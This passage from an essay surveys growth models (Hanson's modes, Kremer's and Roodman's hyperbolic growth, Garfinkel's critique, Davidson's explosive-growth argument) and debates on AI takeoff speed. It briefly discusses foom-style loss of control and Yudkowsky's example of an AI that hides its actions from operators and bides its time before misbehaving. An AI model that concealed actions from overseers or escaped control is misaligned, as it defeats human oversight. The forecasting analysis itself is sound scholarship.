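The most direct way to tell a slow jump from a gear shift is to wait and see whether the gap from the old trend keeps widening. Figures for capital can show the difference sooner. In the example where investment doubles at once, the ratio of capital to output has risen by two thirds by year 20. If faster technical progress had caused a shift to 4.3% growth, the ratio would have fallen by about 10%. Economists can also subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth to get the growth of total factor productivity. This growth stays the same when only investment has risen, rises briefly after a one-time improvement, and is permanently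 higher after a gear shift that comes from technology.

Gerschenkron's spurts look more like level effects than permanent gear shifts, because a country that grows by adopting a backlog of existing technology should slow down as the backlog runs out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that Japan's rapid growth proved to be such catch-up. Catching up would also explain why latecomers grow faster. Parente and Prescott (cited by Aizenman and Spiegel) found that the median country that started before 1950 took 45 years to double its income per head, while the median later starter took 15.

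All this assumes that growth has a steady rate to return to. Roodman points out that models like Solow's produce steady growth only because economists build it in. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, writes that theories that try to explain steady growth from within the model usually need the spillovers from one innovation to the next to have exactly the right strength. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with larger amounts from around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find the same additive pattern. If they are right, productivity plotted on an ordinary scale has kinks, but its percentage growth rate declines slowly after each one, so no gear shift in that rate is quite permanent.

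### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) applies the idea of a gear shift to the whole of human history. Hanson uses 54 estimates of world product from two million BC to the present. Most come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who inferred early output from population by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaces DeLong's figures from before 10,000 BC with two population estimates based partly on genetic evidence, about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

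Hanson first models world product as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant doubling time. A fast-growing term, which can be pictured as a new economy inside the old one, can be negligible for a long time and then overtake the others. Total growth then shifts to a faster rate, although no term changes its own. Industry cannot have been growing this way since the Stone Age, as the model literally implies. A term that doubles every 15 years and dominates by 1903 would have been worth less than one person's subsistence in the early fifteenth century, so it must have started later. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

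The best fit needs four terms, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tries a second model, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. When a = 1, it is the simple sum. The switch is almost instant when a is large and very slow when a is close to zero.

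| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Dominant from, sum | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He takes this to mean that farming replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. With these values, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate. The same part of the transition to industry takes about 430 years, roughly from 1800 to 2230. The farming transition is sharper only relative to the long doubling time before it. On Hanson's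 preferred model, the industrial transition is only about half finished, and nobody has yet seen the steady growth rate that will follow it.

If the next speed-up is as large as the earlier ones, the CES model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he predicts doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month", after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. That speed-up would shorten the 15-year doubling time he gives there to between three weeks and three months. His predicted range fits the CES model's 6.3-year doubling time better.

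He argues that very few innovations can have such an effect, because most improve only a small part of the economy. His leading candidate is machines that could replace most human labour. Computing on its own has not been enough. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that computing has become about 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, while US growth has stayed near 2% a year.

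### How much two or three transitions can support

The CES model contains two transitions between economic modes, with speed-ups of about 240 and 140 times. If the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a single normal distribution, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of 39,000 times, which would mean a doubling time of under two hours. Hanson's forecast is much more precise because he adds a third case, the change from animal brain growth to growth of the hunting population, with a speed-up of about 160 times. With three cases, the interval shrinks to between 48 and 650 times, or doubling times of about four days to seven weeks. Nearly all of the precision comes from comparing brain size with economic output, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable.

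Hanson's forecast has also varied with the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The sum of exponentials gives a range from about three weeks to four years. In a later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" doubling in days. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three eras but gets a doubling time measured in years. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern at all.

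The date of the next transition is even less certain, because it depends on how output is adjusted for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) allowed for them by multiplying the growth in output per head since 1800 by four, a figure he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". With this adjustment, world product had doubled 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming and more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, which made another transition look overdue. The adjustment accounts for two of the industrial doublings, and without them the count is a little over seven, too few to suggest that a transition is overdue.

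The hunting mode rests on very little data. Hanson's estimate of half a million people applies to some time between one million and 500,000 BC, and he dates it to the middle of that range, which fits steady growth well. If the estimate belongs at one million BC, the doubling time lengthened from about 180,000 years to 330,000, and if it belongs at 500,000 BC, the doubling time shortened from about 270,000 years to 160,000. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, prefers to start at 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially conjectural. A series that starts there has almost no hunting era, which leaves the transition to industry as the only well-documented one.

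The CES model, which produces the two-week forecast, has done worse than the sum of exponentials on two tests. Hanson ran the first, using data that stopped in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in world product over the twentieth century and the CES model a 22-fold rise, while his series shows a 37-fold rise. The second test is growth since he wrote. From 2000 to 2019, the CES model implies growth by a factor of about 2.7, and the sum of exponentials about 2.4. World product doubled over that period, according to Roodman, and an allowance for new goods at DeLong's average rate would raise the figure to about 2.3.

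It is also unclear whether history contains separate modes. Hanson reports an average error of less than 2% for each of his models and 10% for the best hyperbola, but his models have eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a simple hyperbola. On Roodman's graph of output since 10,000 BC, a single accelerating curve fits well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations". In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman warns that adding an unspecified error term makes any curve fit, and that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to settle the question.

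## Acceleration without a break: hyperbolic growth

Roodman's single curve through twelve thousand years of output is a case of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level of output. An economy can grow this way if output pays for new ideas and new ideas raise output. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, unlike a plough or most other products. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster.

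In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman gives an example of how quickly this feedback builds up. His imaginary economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment, it has two units of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36. After another generation, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, 9-fold and 49-fold in successive generations. Without any improvement in technology, output would only have doubled each generation.

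### The equation and its singularity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot wrote the feedback as a single equation:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is the level, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the level. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires B to be exactly zero.

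The simplest accelerating case is B = 1, where dy/dt = s × y². Dividing both sides by y² and integrating gives

1/y = 1/y₀ − st, or y = y₀ / (1 − s × y₀ × t)

where y₀ is the starting level. The reciprocal of the level falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero the level is infinite. This happens at time 1/(s × y₀), which is one divided by the initial growth rate (hence the 33.3 years for an index that starts out growing at 3%). For any positive B, the solution is

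y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

and the wait is one divided by B times the initial growth rate, or 61 years if B is 0.55. The level can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. That is half as long when B = 1, and 68% as long when B = 0.55, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited number of years.

Smooth feedback can also closely resemble an abrupt change. In an equation from *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), the growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to the level. Suppose the constant is 0.1% a year and the feedback at first adds only a hundredth of that. The growth rate then takes about 3,900 years to reach 0.2%, another 600 to reach 1%, and only about a century more to diverge. A historian would probably date a revolution to the last few centuries, even though the same equation applied throughout.

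### Why the model has to fail

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite and thought that social or biological limits would hold it down.

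Population stayed close to the curve for three decades, until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, although growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. A fall in the growth rate, like a rise, takes a long time to have a visible effect on the level. To stay on the curve, humanity would have needed a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months by late 2025, which is faster than people can have children. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) therefore predicts that the hyperbola will fail once the time left before the singularity is about as long as a human life.

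Economists also treat infinite output as a sign that the equation omits something that will soon matter. Robert Solow joked that passing every bound eventually is different from being able to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman suggests that the equation omits the time inventions take to spread, how people adjust their investment to their circumstances, and the energy and natural resources that production uses up. When he adds a stock of resources that growth depletes, his simulated economy still takes off, but it exhausts the resources and output collapses. The impossibility of infinite output therefore does not rule out acceleration over thousands of years.

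### Kremer's million years of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the equation from two assumptions about life before modern times. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, population grows until income per head falls back to its old level. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries and reported support for this, finding that better technology and land led to larger populations that were not significantly richer. With land fixed, Kremer writes output as A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

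He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population's growth rate must then be proportional to its size, which is the case B = 1. If ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B falls to about two thirds, but the curve still has a singularity.

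Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The last column of the table shows the growth rate divided by the population. This ratio would be constant if the two were exactly proportional.

| Year | Population, millions | Growth until the next estimate, % a year | Growth per billion people, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
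| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 6.7 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

Kremer finds that growth was on average about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and his estimates of B range from 0.9 to 1.4. Between 1700 and 1960, the ratio in the last column stays between 0.3 and 0.7. The ancient ratios vary twentyfold, but they hardly affect his regression because growth rates were so small. The good overall fit is therefore mostly evidence about recent centuries. Even for those centuries, the evidence against a break is mixed, because Kremer finds no break at 1800 when he uses all the data but finds one when he ends the data in 1960.

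Kremer's second test does not need ancient growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the order of the regions by land area, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. The simplest version of the model also predicts population density much less well than it predicts the ranking. It gives the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, compared with an estimated 0.36.

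### Roodman's curve with chance built in

Kremer's regression treats each period's error as added at the end, but a plague or an early invention changes the level, and through it all later growth. Roodman therefore adds a random shock to the growth rate at every moment, along with a small constant for decay, and lets the effects accumulate. He applies the model to gross world product, which in his data rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices. The first figure is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

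His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories he simulates from the fitted model. Those histories vary widely. In a set of twenty that start in 10,000 BC, one diverges by 3000 BC and others have not diverged by AD 5000. For paths that start in 2019, the median date of divergence is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never diverges is about 1 in 10^69. Within the model, randomness therefore barely makes the singularity avoidable, though Roodman had hoped it would.

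The date depends on the data. It moves to 2041 if Roodman includes three older figures that go back to one million BC, and to 2060 if he also uses annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade. For population alone it is 2175, because the model then has to fit the fall in birth rates. With DeLong's estimates, which end in 2000, the median date was 2022, but growth did not explode that year.

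Roodman tests whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the past by fitting the model only to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of the forecast based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 also lies above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those forecasts include the earlier surge. If the model were right, three results this high would occur in a row somewhere among his 14 dates only about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past. The revolution looks like a ripple on his graph partly because the vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold rise in output.

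The four figures since 1990 are all unusually low. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that diverges in 2047 would have risen 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019, whereas world output doubled. By 2019 it would have been growing at about 6.5% a year, nearly twice the actual average over those two decades. Actual growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century, and slower in recent decades, than the best-developed version of the smooth curve implies.

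### Why the acceleration stopped

In Kremer's model, improving technology eventually brings hyperbolic growth to an end. Population can grow only as fast as people have children, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per head starts to rise. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but beyond some point they have fewer, because raising a child takes time that could earn higher wages and because parents invest more in each child's education. This shift to smaller families, part of the demographic transition, broke the feedback because more output no longer led to more people.

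Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change to about 1880 in the leading economies. Their income per head has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year since about 1900. World population kept accelerating until the 1960s because poorer countries went through the transition later.

The same research process can produce both patterns. Suppose that ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so that

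growth rate of A = g × p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

where ψ measures how much research gains from extra people, and φ is below one when past discoveries make further percentage gains harder. This growth rate can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that technology grows at ψ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of population. Kremer shows that ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 fit both eras. If population grows by 1% a year regardless of income, technology grows by a steady 2%. If population expands whenever technology allows it, as in Malthus's world, the same two numbers give hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The research equation does not change between the two eras. What changes is how births respond to income.

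Roodman is less sure that population explains the steadiness. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but economic growth per head did not fall. A defender of the theory can answer that the number of researchers kept rising much faster than the population, but the number cannot outpace the population indefinitely. Davidson therefore considers stagnation a serious possibility for this century.

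### How AI could restore the feedback

Davidson also considers the opposite outcome, explosive growth, which he defines as gross world product growing more than 30% a year, enough to double it every 2.6 years. Before 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. If AI systems could replace people very effectively in both production and research, more output could fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This loop would also avoid the twenty-year wait for a new researcher to grow up. Davidson thinks it should lead to accelerating growth by default, as the earlier loop did.

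In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation would put 30% only decades away. Davidson weighs this against a century of steady growth in the leading countries, the lack of any precedent for 30%, and the chance that a few tasks that are hard to automate would hold back the rest. Experts in a survey he cites forecast, on average, 2.1% annual growth per head up to 2100, but they had been shown only twentieth-century data and were not asked about extreme outcomes. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

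An economy could cross the threshold for explosive growth in this sense without approaching a singularity. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

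Doubly exponential growth, where the growth rate eventually grows exponentially, is an example of Type I. If growth starts at 3% and the rate doubles every 33 years, it passes 30% after about 110 years and output never diverges. On a hyperbola that starts at 3% with B = 1, growth passes 30% after 30 years and output diverges about three years later. This hyperbola would still meet Paul Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, which is that output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A gear shift from 3% to a constant 35% would be explosive by Davidson's definition but would belong to neither type. Not every Type II explosion is hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a curve that grows more slowly than any hyperbola until just before the end, yet reaches infinity in a finite time.

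### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was ever a long hyperbolic trend. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. Much of his case concerns data quality. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used series, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made numbers up.

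Agreement between the data sets is weak evidence that they are accurate, because many of them share sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) traces both Kremer's series and the early part of Angus Maddison's, the standard source for historical output, largely to McEvedy and Jones. Roodman's series also relies on McEvedy and Jones for population.

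The apparent acceleration before 1500 could be due to fairly small errors in the population estimates. In Kremer's table, population grew 42-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1 and 2.5-fold in the next fifteen hundred, so the later yearly rate is faster. But the two rates would be equal if the population in AD 1 were 231 million instead of 170 million, a correction of 36%. A database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for the population at that date. Roodman's own check moves the date of divergence by only a few years, but it raises or lowers all the old figures together, so it does not test the effect of an error in one crucial figure alone.

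When Garfinkel fits the equation to population before 1700, he gets a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean no acceleration. Roodman replies in the comments that the value of 1 is unimportant, since any positive B leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agrees that whether B is positive matters more than whether it equals 1. Because his range allows for considerable acceleration as well as none, it is weak evidence that growth was steady.

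Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still prefers a model of smooth acceleration with noise. A series of three exponentials needs more parameters and, in his view, fits the period after 1500, where the data are best, very badly. Garfinkel answers that a single transition could easily take several centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World's population an unrepeatable boost in that same period. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in different ways. For example, nomadic foragers could accumulate little capital, and farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals.

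Both sides rely partly on what they expected before looking at the data. Christiano gives more weight to simplicity, and Garfinkel to the accounts of economic historians. Neither seems unreasonable given how little we can conclude from the ancient figures, and Garfinkel himself considers the two readings about equally plausible.

### Continuation or break

If growth followed a single hyperbola, the Industrial Revolution continued an old trend, and the change to explain is the end of acceleration in the twentieth century. In a series of growth modes like Hanson's, the revolution is itself a break, and steady growth afterwards is normal. The sudden rise in living standards is not enough to decide between these accounts. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a single growth model in which living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise dramatically.

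The choice also affects what to expect from AI. If the feedback between people and ideas drove the whole acceleration, then restoring it should be enough to start the acceleration again. If farming and industry each depended on conditions of their own, a forecaster has to judge whether AI is a change of the same order, which can't be read off the curve. Still, the two views lead to forecasts that are closer than this contrast suggests. Garfinkel says that two past accelerations would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, though a lower chance than the hyperbola gives. Davidson has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the ancient figures. It is based on models of modern growth, which typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

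The two readings differ most over the period between the spread of farming and about 1500. In Kremer's figures, population rose 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500. If B is 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about twelvefold over that time, whereas a single farming mode implies no lasting rise. Reliable estimates for a few widely spaced dates would test this better than a yearly series, because wars and epidemics dominate short-run changes in population.

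Regions that had little contact with one another could provide independent tests, but Roodman finds the series for the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa too short or too uncertain. Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. The studies Garfinkel collects show bursts of growth in several regions, usually attributed to the start of intensive agriculture. Christiano objects that random variation around a smooth acceleration would produce similar bursts, and that changes in how people lived or what they made may alter the number of remains. Dating the start of intensive agriculture in each region without using the population figures would help. Bursts that consistently followed it, whatever the population size, would favour separate modes, while growth that depended mainly on population size would favour the hyperbola.

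## Sudden takeoff: speed, warning and feedback

In hyperbolic growth, the last few doublings come within years or even months of one another, although growth follows the same equation throughout. Forecasters who warn of a sudden AI takeoff worry about how little time this leaves, whether or not any trend breaks. But they do not all measure the same period, so a takeoff can be slow by one definition and fast by another.

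### What each definition measures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the calendar time between an AI system reaching roughly human level and its intelligence vastly exceeding that of all humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to react and for researchers to test each slightly stronger system. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Some critics would rather measure the interval by how much AI safety work it requires, which is more relevant but harder to count. The starting point is also hard to date, because AI may surpass people at some tasks long before others. Tobias Baumann therefore proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises.

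Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom", or hard takeoff, is a claim about both where growth happens and how fast. In this scenario, a single AI system improves its own design, the improved version makes further improvements, and the system soon becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Yudkowsky later suggested that self-improvement might not be necessary. Robin Hanson rejects foom because he expects many projects to advance together. His view is often called slow, which is misleading because he thinks AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

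Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. If output doubles within a year without meeting these conditions, the takeoff is fast, and if it never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff.

Matthew Barnett prefers to ask whether a takeoff is continuous. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), he uses the word for a scenario in which powerful AI arrives roughly as an extrapolation of past progress would suggest, with no single project leaping far ahead of every earlier one. His example is GANs, a family of image-generating programs. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic, but each paper had improved only a little on the one before.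 A continuous takeoff can still leave some groups far more powerful than others. Rifles improved gradually, but they gave the countries that could manufacture them a large advantage over those that could not.

Some readers objected to the word "continuous" and suggested "gradual" or "incremental", since a continuous curve can be almost vertical. It can also be hard to predict, as the sigmoid example showed. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. He is describing Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. This forecast involves no sudden leap, and Bostrom would call it moderate, but three years is very little time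 for a society to adjust to losing its jobs.

### Christiano's criterion on four paths

Suppose world output follows a hyperbola with B = 1 and is eight years from its singularity. It doubles each time half the remaining time passes, so the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year. The four-year doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff. Suppose instead that output has been doubling every 15 years and abruptly starts doubling every year. It rises by only 20% in the four years before the switch, so this takeoff is fast.

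In these two cases, the slow takeoff is smooth and the fast one abrupt, but two further paths don't fit that pattern. Growth never slows on any of the four paths, so the criterion amounts to whether output at least doubles in the four years just before the first one-year doubling.

| Path of world output | Abrupt changes in growth | Rise in the four years before | Rise in the last year before | Takeoff |
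|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, B = 1 | none | 200% | 50% | slow |
| Hyperbola, B = 3 | none | 65% | 23% | fast |
| 15-year doublings, then one-year doublings | one | 20% | 5% | fast |
| 15-year doublings, one four-year doubling, then one-year doublings | two | 100% | 19% | slow |

On a hyperbola with B = 3, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the one before, so growth passes through the intermediate speeds too quickly to complete a four-year doubling. The same happens whenever B is above 2, because each doubling then takes less than a quarter as long as the last. The fourth path counts as slow even though it has two sudden gear shifts.

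A path can therefore be smooth and still leave little time to react. Even on the hyperbola with B = 1, anyone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish before acting would have only four years left before the curve reached infinity. A path that meets Christiano's criterion guarantees some warning, since world output has never doubled in four years and people would notice if it did. That warning is less useful if the dangerous events come before it.

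Changing the time scale lets us test the criterion on the past as well. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It finds two such cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did the same between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Both cases rest on the speculative ancient estimates that Garfinkel criticises. The Industrial Revolution is not such a case, so a takeoff that repeated its pattern at a higher speed would be slow in Christiano's sense.

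### Would weaker AI come first, and would it matter?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues for a slow takeoff. He says that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as the better one would. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

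Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about wording. Christiano says that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, by which he means longer before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts to come later, counting from today. Both statements can be true, since the two men would date the arrival of superintelligence differently.

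Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first, but he thinks they may come only just before. He points out that a nuclear pile in Chicago could almost sustain a chain reaction about an hour before one actually could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. So the first premise is nearly always true in some sense, but it supports a slow takeoff only if the weaker versions come years earlier.

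He mainly disputes the second premise, that a slightly worse AI would have an only slightly smaller effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Incentives can also change abruptly at a threshold. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, while one that was certain it could hide everything might misbehave.

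In his essay, Christiano replies that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and would have earned enormous profits. Yudkowsky agrees that people may make money from precursors, such as an excellent translation program, but doubts that the profits would amount to a doubling of the world economy. He also thinks the argument assumes there are no thresholds, which is the point in dispute.

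The two also disagree about how long new technology takes to spread. Christiano expects the delay to shrink gradually as AI improves. Yudkowsky blames much of it on regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology does not remove. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, he says, because design is no longer the slow part. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, whereas Christiano's view implies a period in which AI visibly speeds up the world economy.

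Effects can be sudden even when the underlying progress is steady. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone reports an improvement in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The Soviet R-7 missile similarly surprised anyone who watched transatlantic travel times instead of rocket speeds. Steady progress therefore helps forecasters only if they know what to measure and roughly where the threshold for large effects lies.

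### Chimpanzees, humans and a threshold for intelligence

Yudkowsky's most important example is human evolution. Human brains are about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. In Alexander's summary, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI has a similar threshold, it could remain a set of useful specialized systems for decades until somebody crosses it by finding the missing ingredient or making a system large enough.

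Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for producing technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful and will look for such changes at every stage. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales could jump overnight when it sets one up, but few companies miss such an obvious gain for long.

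Yudkowsky grants that deliberate design should follow a somewhat different curve, but argues that evolution still shows something about what is possible. Adding relatively few genes to an ape produced a brain that could master subjects its ancestors had never met, so there must be a fairly small change that produces very general ability. In 2021, he described GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, as having only a "weirdly shallow" generality. Developers might therefore find the deeper kind before the shallow kind had time to double the world economy.

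The evidence from evolution seems to show that a small change in design can have a very large effect, which is enough to make a threshold plausible. It is a much weaker guide to how likely AI developers are to meet one, because Christiano has a good explanation for why evolution would skip the intermediate steps. Alexander, who was persuaded that the example deserves little weight, also notes that how fast the change appears depends heavily on the timescale. About seven million years of intermediate species separate chimpanzees from humans. Relative to the 500 million years since animals became diverse, that is equivalent to about one year of the history of AI since 1955, a comparison he calls forced.

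### Which past technologies to compare with AI

Christiano takes steady improvement as the normal pattern, and his examples include computers, ships, chess programs and world output. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein structures astonished specialists. He complains that Christiano, in his essay, treats smooth progress as the default without defending that choice, and that Christiano then dismisses the counterexamples one by one.

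Neither list settles the question, since each contains the cases that suit its author. The broader searches by AI Impacts and Nuño Sempere suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, which is a reason to start from Christiano's expectation without much confidence in it. According to Alexander, Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. To move far from that figure, a forecaster would need to know something about how AI works, such as whether its usefulness depends on several abilities that are of little use separately. Yudkowsky wants to argue about how AI works, so he puts more weight on self-improvement than on historical analogies.

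### World output as a late signal

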